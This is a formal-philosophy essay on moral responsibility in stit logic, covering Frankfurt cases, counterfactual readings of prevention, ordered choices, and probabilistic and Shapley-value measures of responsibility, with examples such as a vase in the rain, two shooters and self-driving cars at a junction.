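| Reading of "could have done otherwise" | Deliberative stit | Achievement stit |
|---|---|---|
| φ might have failed | always true | always true |
| The agent might have refrained | always true | true if there are no busy choosers |
| The agent could have refrained | always true | can be false |
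| The agent had a strategy for not doing it | always true | always true |
| The agent could have seen to ¬φ | can be false | can be false |

A model with finitely many moments has no busy choosers, so they don't affect cases like the car or the river. The difference between "might" and "could" does affect practical cases, because a person who passes up one opportunity to cause harm often gets another.

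### Jones and Black

These results concern what follows from having done something. Frankfurt argues that a person can be responsible for doing something he had no alternative to doing.

Frankfurt begins with a man called Jones, who has decided for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. If panic at the threat made him forget his earlier decision, he is not responsible for the action. If he is so stubborn that no threat could move him, he is responsible, but the threat never took away his alternatives. In the version that interests Frankfurt, the threat would have been enough to make Jones act, but he acted because of his earlier decision and not because of the threat. Frankfurt thinks Jones is then fully responsible.

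A critic can object that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his intentions. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide against the action, Black will make him decide to do it and carry it out, by hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Suppose the action is shooting a man. Jones decides by himself to shoot, and Black does nothing.

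Jones had no alternative to shooting, but Frankfurt finds it clear that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had not been there. His inability to do otherwise doesn't help explain why he shot, so Frankfurt thinks it shouldn't affect how we judge him.

### The shooting as a stit model

If Black is certain to succeed, only two histories matter at the moment when Jones chooses: one where he shoots by his own decision, and one where he wavers and Black makes him shoot. The victim dies on both, so □death is true. Jones is therefore not actively responsible for the death under either the weak or the strong condition. He isn't passively responsible either, because no choice of his would have kept the victim alive. Dropping the negative condition would make Jones responsible, but it would make every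 bystander responsible too.

Some stit theorists avoid acquitting Jones by allowing that Black might have failed. He can't simply be a second agent who chooses, at the same moment as Jones, whether to intervene. Black intervenes only if Jones wavers, so no history would combine his intervention with Jones's shooting unprompted, and independence would fail. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, gets round this with a device that Black may have put in Jones's head. The device is either there or not, independently of what Jones chooses, and it takes control only if he decides against the killing. That gives four histories:

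- *h*₁: Jones decides to shoot, and the device is there but stays idle. The victim dies.
- *h*₂: Jones decides not to shoot, and the device makes him do it. The victim dies.
- *h*₃: Jones decides to shoot, and there is no device. The victim dies.
- *h*₄: Jones decides not to shoot, and there is no device. The victim lives.

History *h*₁ represents Frankfurt's story. Jones's cell there is {*h*₁, *h*₃}, and the victim dies on both histories, so [Jones]death is true. The death was not settled, because the victim lives on *h*₄. Jones is therefore actively responsible under the weak condition, as Bentzen concludes. On *h*₂, Jones's choice not to shoot left it possible for the victim to live, so he isn't responsible, which also seems right.

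Under the strong condition, Jones is not responsible on *h*₁, since deciding not to shoot would not have guaranteed survival. He is also not responsible on *h*₃, where there is no device and he commits an ordinary murder, because the possibility that someone had tampered with his brain is enough to make ◇[Jones]¬death false. This result seems to me worse than the one for Frankfurt's own case, because on *h*₃ the victim would have survived if Jones had decided differently.

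The weak condition also has an awkward consequence. On *h*₁ the device's cell is {*h*₁, *h*₂}, and the victim dies on both histories. If we replace the device with Black's decision to stand guard, Black is actively responsible for the death in the same sense as Jones, although he never did anything to the victim. Bentzen accepts that the device is responsible in this "agentive" sense, and distinguishes such responsibility from having actually caused the death.

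A more basic difficulty concerns time. If Black implanted the device yesterday, the histories without it are no longer open when Jones chooses. Only *h*₁ and *h*₂ remain, so the death is settled after all. This is easy to miss because Bentzen's models leave time out. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) criticises another formal account of Frankfurt cases, in which the victim in effect dies if Jones poisons him or Black adopts his preferred strategy. If those conditions are independent, both can fail and the victim can live. But in the story, Black is a perfect observer and manipulator who acts whenever Jones does not, so they can't both fail.

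We can match the order of events by letting Black choose after Jones. There are three histories at Jones's moment: he shoots, he wavers and Black makes him shoot, or he wavers and Black relents. If Jones shoots, he meets the weak condition because Black might have relented, but fails the strong one because Black might have made him shoot. Black has only one cell at that moment, so Black is not responsible for the death. These verdicts are better than those of the four-history model, but they still depend on the possibility that Black relents. Frankfurt can remove that possibility, since he allows a programmed machine or blind natural forces to replace Black.

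### Is Jones responsible for something narrower?

Defenders of the principle often reply that Jones did have an alternative, which we miss because we describe the outcome too broadly. Robert Kane, whom Bentzen quotes, gives the usual version of this reply, which is that Jones is responsible for killing the man *on his own* and could have avoided that by wavering and forcing Black to step in.

This reply works in the model where Black is certain to succeed. Let ψ be "the victim dies by Jones's own decision". Then ψ is true on the history where Jones shoots unprompted and false on the one where Black intervenes. Jones's choice guarantees ψ, and his other choice would have guaranteed ¬ψ. So he is actively and passively responsible for ψ, even under the strong condition.

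Copp (1997), in *Defending the principle of alternate possibilities*, defends the principle for blameworthiness using a similarly fine-grained view of what we blame people for and the maxim that "ought" implies "can". His reasoning is presumably that to blame Jones is to hold that he ought not to have done what he did, so he must have been able not to do it. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) distinguishes several versions of the maxim, including one on which norms may require only what can still come about. By that standard, with Black in place, norms could not require that the victim live, but they could require that Jones not kill him by his own decision.

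In his original paper, Frankfurt grants that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or through Black's intervention, but insists that Jones performs the same action either way. The stit theorist Katarzyna Paprzycka suggested in 2002 that Jones isn't really acting when the device controls him, so it would be false to say he murders the victim. Bentzen disagrees, arguing that just as someone who accidentally bumps into another person has still bumped into them, Jones still kills when the device controls him.

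The formal version of the reply also fails to show that Jones is responsible for the death, because an agent who deliberatively sees to ψ need not see to its consequences. Moreover, a narrower outcome of this kind can always be found. Suppose an agent's choice guarantees φ, and let K state that she makes that choice. If she has at least one other cell, she is actively responsible for φ ∧ K even under the strong condition, because any other choice would have made K false. When Alice pushes the car, she is responsible in this sense for "2 + 2 = 4 and Alice pushes". This shows that she could have refrained from pushing, but not that she had any influence on arithmetic. Similarly, the reply shows that Jones is responsible for how the victim died, but his accusers also hold him responsible for the fact that the victim died.

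The details of Frankfurt's example can remove even the narrower alternative. Frankfurt imagines that Jones's face always twitches when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. Suppose Black would have taken a twitch as a sign that Jones was going to spare the victim, and would have stepped in before Jones decided, but there is no twitch. If its absence means that Jones is certain to shoot, then by the time he decides, he shoots unprompted on every open history. He has only one choice cell, and ψ is settled. The tree branched earlier, when his face might have twitched, but Jones does not choose whether his face twitches.

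A defender of the principle can answer with a dilemma. If the missing twitch settles what Jones will decide, he had no open choice when he decided, and people who think responsibility requires one won't agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't settle the matter, he could still have decided to spare the victim after Black had stopped watching for signs, so he had an alternative. Frankfurt rightly says that his example doesn't presuppose determinism, because nothing earlier need have determined the twitch. But the dilemma concerns the interval between the twitch and the decision, so its first half still applies. This seems to me the best defence of the principle in stit terms, since it doesn't redescribe the outcome. It doesn't answer the simpler case in which Black waits until Jones has begun to waver. In that case Jones has two cells when he chooses, but the victim dies in both.

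Frankfurt's replacement for the principle is that people are not morally responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. This rightly doesn't excuse Jones, who shot because he wanted to, but it does excuse someone who acts purely under irresistible pressure. Basic stit logic can't state this principle because it doesn't represent an agent's reasons. Canavotto thinks that stit logic has trouble more generally with agents who don't act independently of one another, and adds causal notions to the logic to deal with them. Black is such an agent, since whether he acts depends entirely on what Jones is about to do.

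## If an agent had chosen differently, what would the others have done?

Black's whole plan is to react to Jones, which makes the case unusual. But other people complicate the phrase "could have prevented" even when nobody is reacting to anybody. To judge whether Alice could have prevented an outcome, we imagine that she made a different choice, and then we have to decide what to imagine about everyone else. Stit logicians have two main ways of doing this:

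- On the **guarantee reading**, ◇[a]¬φ, agent a had a choice that excluded φ whatever the others did.
- On the **others-fixed reading**, ⟨Ag∖{a}⟩[Ag]¬φ, a had a choice that excluded φ given what the others actually did.

The definition of passive responsibility used so far, φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ, uses the guarantee reading. Sergot proposed the others-fixed reading after finding that the guarantee reading gives the wrong result in a simple example about a vase.

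### The vase in the rain

Alice and Bob can each carry a vase out of the house or leave it alone. Rain will ruin it if it is outside. Alice carries it out, Bob does nothing, and it rains. Most people would say Alice ruined the vase.

Sergot's model has six histories, because it leaves out the case where both agents carry the vase. Streit adds two histories for that case, so that independence holds. Whether it rains is a matter of chance and doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

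| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry it out | *h*₁: ruined | *h*₂: intact |
| Only Alice carries it out | *h*₃: ruined | *h*₄: intact |
| Only Bob carries it out | *h*₅: ruined | *h*₆: intact |
| Neither carries it out | *h*₇: intact | *h*₈: intact |

The actual history is *h*₃. Alice's cell there is {*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄}, and the vase survives on two of these histories, so she isn't actively responsible. On the guarantee reading she couldn't have prevented the damage either, because her other cell, {*h*₅, *h*₆, *h*₇, *h*₈}, includes *h*₅, where Bob carries the vase into the rain. So ◇[Alice]¬ruined is false, and she isn't passively responsible, because Bob could have done what she did, even though he didn't.

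On the others-fixed reading, Bob stays idle, so his cell is {*h*₃, *h*₄, *h*₇, *h*₈}. If Alice had also left the vase alone, their joint cell would have been {*h*₇, *h*₈}, and the vase is intact on both histories. So ⟨Bob⟩[{Alice, Bob}]¬ruined is true on *h*₃, and Alice could have prevented the damage. Bob could not have prevented it, because with Alice's choice held fixed, the possible joint cells are {*h*₁, *h*₂} and {*h*₃, *h*₄}, and each contains a rainy history on which the vase is ruined.

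The formula needs [Ag] at the end because of the rain. Without it we get ⟨Ag∖{a}⟩¬φ, the condition in Lorini and Schwarzentruber's formula for regret. Bob meets that condition on *h*₃ because the vase survives on *h*₄, even though he does the same thing on both and only the weather differs. Even Carol, reading on her bench, would meet it. The problem doesn't arise in Lorini and Schwarzentruber's models, which leave nothing to chance. When chance plays a part, [Ag] ensures that a different choice, and not just better luck, would have saved the vase. Replacing [Ag] with [Alice] doesn't work, because [Alice] lets Bob's choice vary again and so brings back *h*₅.

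Sergot also tries two formulas based directly on the words "if a had acted differently". One requires that φ *would* then have been false, meaning false on every history outside a's actual cell. He calls this hopeless when there is more than one agent. It fails for Alice because of *h*₅, and it is at least as strong as the guarantee reading, since every alternative, not just one, has to exclude φ.

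The other formula requires only that φ *might* have been false, which means false on at least one history outside a's actual cell. Sergot finds this idea in a 1977 book by Ingmar Pörn, who developed an early logic of "bringing it about". He rejects it as too weak. In the vase example, if Bob had carried the vase out too, it might not have rained, as on *h*₂. So under this formula, Bob would be responsible along with Alice, even though he never touched the vase.

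### Which reading is stronger?

If agents choose independently, the guarantee reading implies the others-fixed one. To prove this, let *h* be the actual history and suppose ◇[a]¬φ is true there. Then agent a has a cell *K* on which φ is false throughout. By independence, *K* shares at least one history *k* with the cells that the other agents chose on *h*. On *k*, the others choose as they do on *h*, while a chooses *K*. The joint cell of all agents around *k* lies inside *K*, because adding agents can only shrink a cell. So φ is false throughout that joint cell, which makes [Ag]¬φ true on *k* and therefore ⟨Ag∖{a}⟩[Ag]¬φ true on *h*.

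The converse fails, as the vase shows: on *h*₃ the others-fixed reading is true of Alice and the guarantee reading is false.

The weaker reading implies that the rock-paper-scissors player who showed rock against paper could have prevented her failure to win, even though she had no way to know what her opponent would show. Streit thinks the choice between the readings depends on background assumptions about what the agents know. If they know what the others will do, holding the others' actions fixed makes sense, and if they don't, the guarantee reading seems more appropriate.

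But Streit points out that Alice seems responsible for the vase whether or not she knows what Bob will do, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In his view, she seems responsible because leaving the vase inside would have made the damage less likely on either approach. Expressing this requires adding probabilities to the logic.

### Plans, strategies and excuses

The same choice arises when agents act over several steps. Parker and colleagues adopt the others-fixed reading for plans, which are fixed lists of actions. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and a different plan by that agent would have avoided it, given the same initial state and the same actions by everyone else.

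In one of their examples, two vehicles are at a junction, and each can move or wait at each of two steps. If both move at the same step before either has crossed, they collide and neither gets across. Suppose that both wait twice. Since the other vehicle waited, the first could have crossed by moving, so it is passively responsible for not having crossed. On the guarantee reading it wouldn't be, because whichever step it had chosen to move at, the other vehicle might have moved at the same one.

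"Holding the others fixed" is harder to define when they can react. A strategy, unlike a plan, specifies how an agent responds to whatever has happened so far. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that a history reveals everyone's actions but not their strategies, because it shows only how they responded to what actually happened. They therefore begin with the case in which we know the strategy of the environment, meaning everything outside the agent. If we know only the history, they count the agent as passively responsible when it would be so under at least one environment strategy that fits the history.

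They also define a stricter notion, **inexcusable passive responsibility**, which requires that the agent had an alternative strategy that would have avoided the outcome and that *dominates* the strategy it used. One strategy dominates another if it avoids the outcome against every environment strategy against which the other does. The agent then can't use ignorance of what the environment would do as an excuse, because the alternative was at least as safe in every case.

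Their example is a robot that looks after a plant and can water it in the morning, in the evening, at both times or not at all. The plant needs watering exactly once. If the robot waters it in the morning and it rains in the evening, the plant gets water twice. The robot is passively responsible, because the rain alone would have been enough. But it has an excuse, since never watering would have been the wrong strategy on a dry day. If the robot instead never waters the plant and no rain falls, the plant gets no water at all. The robot then has no excuse, because watering would have prevented this in any weather.

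De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can always choose a strategy that carries no risk of inexcusable passive responsibility. However, it can't always avoid the risk of ordinary passive responsibility. For example, when the plant needs watering exactly once, any strategy the robot chooses could make it passively responsible.

The stricter notion also handles the earlier cases well. If we treat Bob and the weather together as Alice's environment, leaving the vase inside dominates carrying it out. The vase survives being carried out only if the weather is dry, and then it would have survived inside too. Alice therefore has no excuse, even though none of her choices guaranteed the vase's safety. The rock-paper-scissors player does have an excuse, because scissors would have beaten paper but not scissors, which rock would have beaten. Dominance therefore seems to capture what both readings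 missed, which is whether the alternative would have been at least as good however things turned out.

### What the others would have done by default

None of these tests uses information about how the others tend to behave. The guarantee reading covers everything they could have done, and the others-fixed reading covers only what they did. In *Choice-Driven Counterfactuals*, Canavotto and Pacuit (2022) study counterfactuals whose truth depends on how agents are expected to act. They extend stit logic by marking some of an agent's available actions as **deviant**, meaning that they don't fit the agent's default behaviour. The default may come from a habit, a preference, a duty or, for an artificial agent, a program, but it doesn't remove any options. In her thesis, Canavotto contrasts someone who normally cheats at cards, who can avoid cheating, with someone whose legs are hit by a heavy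 rolling ball, who can't avoid falling.

Her main example is a coin game. David nominates either Max or Maxine to flip a coin, and then bets on heads or tails. Max and Maxine each have a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails. Max can see which coin he is flipping, and he always picks the one that makes David lose. Maxine can't see her coins, so she picks at random.

Suppose that David nominates Max and bets heads, and Max flips the tails coin. If we hold Max's action fixed, as Parker and colleagues do with plans, David would have won by betting tails. But Max would have reacted to that bet by flipping the heads coin, so David would still have lost.

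To get this result, Canavotto and Pacuit use the standard account of counterfactuals developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. "If φ were true, ψ would be true" holds when ψ is true on the φ-histories most similar to the actual one. In their **rewind model**, one history is more similar to the actual history than another if:

1. it shares more of its past with the actual history;
2. in case of a tie, fewer agents choose differently at the moment where it branches off;
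3. if there is still a tie, it contains fewer deviant actions.

When all choices are simultaneous, the rule about changing as few agents' choices as possible has the same effect as the others-fixed reading. However, Max chooses after David, so his case depends on the rule about deviant actions. If David bets tails, flipping the tails coin would be deviant for Max.

The **independence model** adds another tie-breaker, just before the count of deviant actions, that ranks histories higher if agents with no relevant default do what they actually did. Its results differ from the rewind model's when David nominates Maxine, bets heads and loses because she happens to flip the tails coin. In the rewind model, we go back to David's bet, change it and let events run forward again. Maxine could then pick either coin, so David *might* have won. In the independence model, nothing connects her pick with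 his bet, so she picks the tails coin again and David *would* have won.

| Who flips the tails coin after David bets heads? | Action held fixed | Rewind model | Independence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | would have won | would have lost | would have lost |
| Maxine | would have won | might have won | would have won |

The independence model seems closer to how people talk after the event. David would surely say that he should have bet tails, and it would be strange to reply that his bet might have affected a coin picked blindly.

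But the independence model needs a criterion for when an agent does "the same thing" in different circumstances. In another of Canavotto's examples, Bob takes an orange and a grapefruit from a basket, leaving an apple and a banana, and Ann takes the banana. Bob could also have taken the orange and the apple, or the grapefruit and the banana. According to the model, Ann would still have taken the banana if Bob had chosen differently, because that keeps her action the same, yet Bob might have taken the banana himself. Canavotto answers that choosing a banana over an apple is a different type of action from choosing a banana over a grapefruit, so the modeller shouldn't give them the same label.

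Mistakes raise another problem. Suppose Max also has a fair coin. He flips it by mistake after David bets heads, and it lands heads. Both models assume that if David had bet tails, Max would have gone back to his default and made David lose. That is plausible if the mistake was a momentary slip. But if someone had put the wrong labels on the coins, Max might well have flipped the fair one again. Canavotto concludes that we can't tell what Max would have done without knowing why he made the mistake.

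Even when we know what the others would have done, we may not know who is responsible. Suppose that Bob waits to see what Alice does and always carries the vase out if she doesn't. The vase would then have been ruined even if Alice had left it alone. "Somebody else would have done it" is usually a poor excuse for the person who did it, but Alice would be excused if responsibility required that the outcome *would* have been avoided, just as Jones is when Black is standing by. In David's case, though, it seems right to take Max's reaction into account, since no bet would have beaten him. The difference may be that Max's reaction was part of how David came to lose, while Bob's reaction never took place.

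### The jumper and the screamer

To take reactions into account, we need to know who is reacting to whom. Sergot shows that a basic stit model may not contain this information. A person stands on top of a high building and may jump. An observer may scream in alarm if the person jumps, but otherwise stays silent. Any jump is fatal, so there are three histories:

- *h*₁: the person jumps and the observer screams. The jumper dies.
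- *h*₂: the person jumps and the observer stays silent. The jumper dies.
- *h*₃: the person doesn't jump and the observer stays silent. Nobody dies.

In a variant of the story, the jumper reacts to the observer. The jumper may jump unprompted, but a scream always triggers a jump. The possible combinations and the cells are the same as before. The jumper's cells are {*h*₁, *h*₂} and {*h*₃}, and the observer's are {*h*₁} and {*h*₂, *h*₃}. Any stit formula about the death must therefore have the same truth value in both stories. The results on *h*₁ are as follows.

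| Condition on *h*₁ | Jumper | Screamer |
|---|---|---|
| Actively responsible for the death (weak condition) | yes | yes |
| Could have prevented it (guarantee reading) | yes | no |
| Could have prevented it (others-fixed reading) | no | no |

The screamer counts as actively responsible because the jumper dies on every history with a scream and survives on *h*₃. That is reasonable if the scream caused the jump, but absurd if the scream was only a reaction to it. Sergot notes that the model makes it settled that if there is a scream, there is a jump. But this is logically equivalent to "if there is no jump, there is no scream", and we can't tell from either statement which event depends on the other.

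The last two rows also show why the earlier proof had to assume that agents choose independently. On the guarantee reading, the jumper could have prevented the death by staying put. On the others-fixed reading, we hold the scream fixed, and no history has a scream without a jump. So the guarantee reading is true and the others-fixed reading is false, the reverse of the vase case. Streit uses a model with this same structure to show that the two readings are logically independent if agents need not choose independently.

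Sergot's first idea for a repair is to hold fixed only those agents whose actions don't depend on a. If F is the set of those agents, the condition becomes

⟨F⟩[F ∪ {a}]¬φ

This formula reduces to the guarantee reading when F is empty and to the others-fixed reading when F contains every agent except a.

When the observer screams because of the jump, F is empty for the jumper, so the jumper could have prevented the death. The observer couldn't have, because the jump stays fixed. When the person jumps because of the scream, neither could have prevented the death alone. The jumper has to take the scream as given, and the observer's silence wouldn't have ruled out an unprompted jump. But they could have prevented it together, so Sergot counts them as jointly responsible. He thinks this approach might work, but it doesn't fit within stit semantics, because nothing in the model determines which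 agents belong to F.

### Putting the choices in order

Sergot's other repair replaces the single moment with a sequence. This fits the usual defence of independence, in which Belnap and Perloff hold that one agent's options can depend on another agent's choice only if that choice lies in the causal past of those options.

If the observer is reacting to the jump, the jump comes first, and at that moment only the jumper has a choice. Jumping guarantees the death and staying put rules it out, so the jumper is responsible under every definition considered so far. By the time the observer can scream, the death is already settled, so the observer isn't responsible for it.

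If the scream triggers the jump, the scream comes first. After a scream the person has only one cell and jumps. After silence the person can jump or stay put. Screaming therefore guarantees a death that wasn't settled, so the observer is actively responsible under the weak condition. The jumper is not, because the death is settled once the scream has happened. (Sergot draws a slightly different tree, in which the person can also jump unprompted at the first moment, but on the history with the scream the verdicts are the same.)

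The ordered models give different results for the two stories, as they should. But in the second story, the observer still couldn't have *prevented* the death on either reading, because the person might have jumped even if the observer had stayed silent. So nobody is responsible under the strong condition. Considering default behaviour can help. If the person would not normally have jumped without the scream, then jumping after silence is deviant, and in Canavotto and Pacuit's models the person would have lived if the observer had stayed silent.

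Sergot doesn't think ordering the choices solves every problem. It also reveals a dependence only when the earlier choice removes some of the later agent's options. If the scream had startled someone who could still have stepped back from the edge, there would be a fourth history on which that person lives, and the scream would no longer guarantee the death. Max and Maxine can each choose either coin however David bets. Without the marks for deviant actions, the part of the tree where Max picks a coin to beat David has the same shape as the part where Maxine picks one blindly.

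## Who is responsible when chance plays a part?

Under every definition so far, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if her choice guaranteed it or another choice would have ruled it out. But many precautions only make harm less likely. A driver who slows down near a school may still hit a child. If a driver speeds and hits a child, but no choice open to her would have reduced the risk to zero, she neither guaranteed the accident nor could have prevented it, so none of these definitions makes her responsible.

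### Two shooters

Streit shows the problem with a case he calls Blanks. Somebody makes Alice and Bob shoot at an innocent person, but each of them can load either a bullet or a harmless blank. One bullet may or may not kill, and two certainly will. Alice and Bob know all this. There are six histories:

- *h*₁: both load bullets, and the victim dies.
- *h*₂: only Alice loads a bullet, and the victim dies.
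- *h*₃: only Alice loads a bullet, and the victim lives.
- *h*₄: only Bob loads a bullet, and the victim dies.
- *h*₅: only Bob loads a bullet, and the victim lives.
- *h*₆: both load blanks, and the victim lives.

The actual history is *h*₁. Alice's cell is {*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃}, and the victim lives on *h*₃, so she isn't actively responsible. If she had loaded a blank, her cell would have been {*h*₄, *h*₅, *h*₆}. Bob's bullet kills the victim on *h*₄, so on the guarantee reading she couldn't have prevented the death. This is true even if we hold Bob's bullet fixed, because the joint cell would then have been {*h*₄, *h*₅}, which still includes *h*₄. By the same reasoning, Bob isn't responsible either.

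The pair is responsible under all three definitions, because two bullets guarantee death and two blanks guarantee survival. But Streit thinks each shooter is also at least partly responsible, which is surely right. The others-fixed reading even has the odd consequence that Alice is not passively responsible because Bob also loaded a bullet. If he had loaded a blank and her single bullet had killed, as on *h*₂, she would have been passively responsible.

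### Adding chances

Streit proposes that an agent is responsible for an outcome when she had an option that would have made it less likely. To express this, he gives every history a positive weight. The chance of φ given a group's choice is the weight of the φ-histories in the group's cell, divided by the weight of the whole cell. Write [G : k]φ for "given G's choice, the chance of φ is k". Streit then has two definitions:

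- **Averaging definition:** φ ∧ [a : k]φ ∧ ◇[a : c]φ, where k > c.
- **Others-fixed definition:** φ ∧ [Ag : k]φ ∧ ⟨Ag∖{a}⟩[Ag : c]φ, where k > c.

In both definitions, k is the chance of the outcome given what a did, and c is its chance under some alternative. The averaging definition weights each thing the others might do by how likely they are to do it, while the others-fixed definition uses only what they actually did.

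Streit gives no numbers for Blanks, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a single bullet has a 0.5 chance of killing, and each shooter has a 0.5 chance of loading a bullet, whatever the other does.

| Chance that the victim dies | Alice loads a bullet | Alice loads a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over Bob's choices | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 |
| Holding Bob's bullet fixed | 1 | 0.5 |

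A blank would have lowered the chance of death on both calculations, so Alice is responsible under both definitions, and so is Bob.

Both definitions also make Alice responsible for the vase ruined in the rain. If it rains with chance *r* and Bob carries the vase out with chance *b*, the average chance of damage is *r* if she carries it out and *r* × *b* if she doesn't. Streit's claim that any positive weights give this verdict is too strong. If the history where only Bob carries the vase into the rain has weight 100 and each of the others has weight 1, the chance of damage is 100/103 when Alice leaves the vase inside and 2/4 when she carries it out. The verdict requires weights that make the rain and Bob's choice independent of Alice's choice.

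### Setting a chance to 0 or 1

Every history has positive weight, so a chance of 1 means that φ is true throughout a cell, and a chance of 0 means that it is false throughout. The earlier definitions are therefore limiting cases.

| | k = 1 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging definition | [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ: active responsibility, weak condition | φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ: passive responsibility, guarantee reading |
| Others-fixed definition | [Ag]φ ∧ ⟨Ag∖{a}⟩¬[Ag]φ | φ ∧ ⟨Ag∖{a}⟩[Ag]¬φ: passive responsibility, others-fixed reading |

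Streit believes that the unnamed formula is new. It means that everyone's choices together guaranteed the outcome, but agent a could have chosen differently so that, given the others' choices, the outcome would not have been guaranteed. Both shooters meet this condition, although it contains no probabilities.

Sergot has another formula that works without probabilities:

φ ∧ [a]⟨Ag⟩φ ∧ ¬□⟨Ag⟩φ

This means that φ happened and that a saw to it that φ was *possible* given everyone's choices. Alice's bullet ensured that the victim might die, whereas two blanks would have made the death impossible. Sergot applies the formula to a firing squad of eight in which any shot might or might not be fatal, and by that formula each shooter is responsible. So Blanks is a counterexample to three particular definitions, but it doesn't prove that a logic of responsibility needs probabilities.

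### Which definition should we use?

Streit thinks that neither probabilistic definition is correct in general, and that the choice between them depends on background assumptions, such as whether the agents know what the others will do. He takes the same view of the two readings of prevention.

That test works well for rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent is equally likely to show each sign, every sign has a two-thirds chance of not winning, so the player who shows rock against paper isn't responsible under the averaging definition. Under the others-fixed definition she is responsible, because scissors would certainly have won. That would be a fair judgment if she had known the opponent would show paper.

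It works badly for the river where either company's load is enough to kill the fish. If each company knows that the other will dump, the others-fixed definition applies and neither is responsible, because the fish would have died anyway. It would be strange if the companies could escape responsibility by telling each other their plans. Under the averaging definition, both are responsible as long as there was some chance that the other would not dump.

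Basing the choice on knowledge is also in tension with Streit's treatment of the probabilities as objective. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021), which concerns climate action, is stricter, holding that beliefs about other people's actions may affect how responsible agents seem but shouldn't affect an ideal observer's verdict. Streit does allow that assumptions other than knowledge could matter. One is whether free choices have objective chances at all. The averaging definition requires a chance that Bob loads a bullet, while the others-fixed definition requires only the chance that the bullets kill.

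We can avoid assigning chances to choices by looking at the lowest chance of harm that people could still achieve. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) calls this the guaranteed likelihood, and in one variant measures responsibility by how much an agent's choices raise it. In Blanks it starts at 0. If we place Alice's choice first, her bullet raises it to 0.5, since Bob can still load a blank, and his bullet then raises it to 1. Each is responsible to degree 0.5. But if either company alone can kill the fish, the company we place first raises the guaranteed likelihood from 0 to 1 and the other does not raise it at all, even if they dump at the same time. The paper criticises this variant for depending too much on timing.

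### Dividing responsibility among agents

The obvious repair is to average over all the orders, as the Shapley value does. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the people who produced it. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use it to define degrees of responsibility. They fix the agents' actual strategies one agent at a time, and assume that all agents whose strategies are not yet fixed do their best to avoid the outcome. An agent's degree is the amount by which fixing her strategy raises the chance of the outcome, averaged over every order. Each polluter gets 0.5 for the dead fish, and with the illustrative chances, each shooter also gets 0.5.

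In the main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and will crash unless at least one stops. Neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the second a 0.6 chance.

| Strategies held fixed | Lowest achievable chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither car's | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Only the first car's | 0.6 |
| Only the second car's | 0.2 |
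| Both cars' | 1 |

Fixing the first car's strategy raises the chance by 0.48 if it is fixed before the second car's and by 0.8 if it is fixed afterwards. The first car's degree of responsibility is the average of the two, 0.64. For the second car, the increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its degree is 0.24. The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work.

Mu and Najib prove that the degrees add up to the avoidable part of the risk, here 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. They also prove that agents who contribute equally get equal degrees, and that an agent who makes no difference gets zero. The memory needed to compute the degrees grows only polynomially with the size of the model. They then let agents weigh responsibility against reward, and give a method for finding combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by switching alone.

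Their further claim that widening an avoidable outcome never lowers an agent's degree is false. Suppose a courier can take one of two roads. The first is certain to damage her parcel, and the second has a 0.9 chance of delaying it but causes no other trouble. She takes the first. Her degree for the damage is 1 − 0 = 1, but her degree for "damage or delay" is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Her degree for delay is 0, so the same case refutes their claim that degrees for mutually exclusive outcomes add up. The figure of 0.1 is reasonable because trouble of some kind was nearly unavoidable, so the measure itself is not at fault.

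### Responsibility for taking a risk

Streit's definitions apply only if the harm occurs. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, drop that requirement. They have in mind offences such as reckless driving or leaving a gun within a child's reach, which people can commit without hurting anyone.

In their first example, a medical adviser must choose a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. Treatments A, B and C reduce this to 55%, 30% and 10%. This case does show that we need probabilities. Each treatment leaves open a history where the patient dies and one where the patient lives, so in basic stit logic no formula about the patient's death can distinguish A, the worst treatment, from C, the best.

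In the other example from Gladyshev and colleagues, a self-driving car on a motorway has a 0.001% risk of an accident. It can keep its current speed, accelerate and raise the risk to 0.005%, or stop in a parking area and eliminate the risk. The researchers define one kind of responsibility for not choosing the safest option and another for raising the existing risk. Under both definitions, the agent must also have known of a suitable alternative.

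| Choice | Risk | Responsible for not choosing the safest option? | Responsible for raising the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 30% | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 10% | no | no |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001% | yes | no |
| Car speeds up | 0.005% | yes | yes |
| Car stops | 0% | no | no |

Each definition suits one example and fails in the other. If agents must always choose the safest option, somebody is responsible for taking a risk on practically every car journey. If they must only avoid raising the risk, the adviser can prescribe A when C is available, because 55% is still less than 60%. The existing risk also depends on which moment we start from, since a driver who is already going dangerously fast doesn't raise the risk by staying at that speed.

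Gladyshev and colleagues think different settings need different definitions, and they regard the logic itself as their main contribution. They give a complete set of axioms for it and show that a computer can check a formula against a model in polynomial time.

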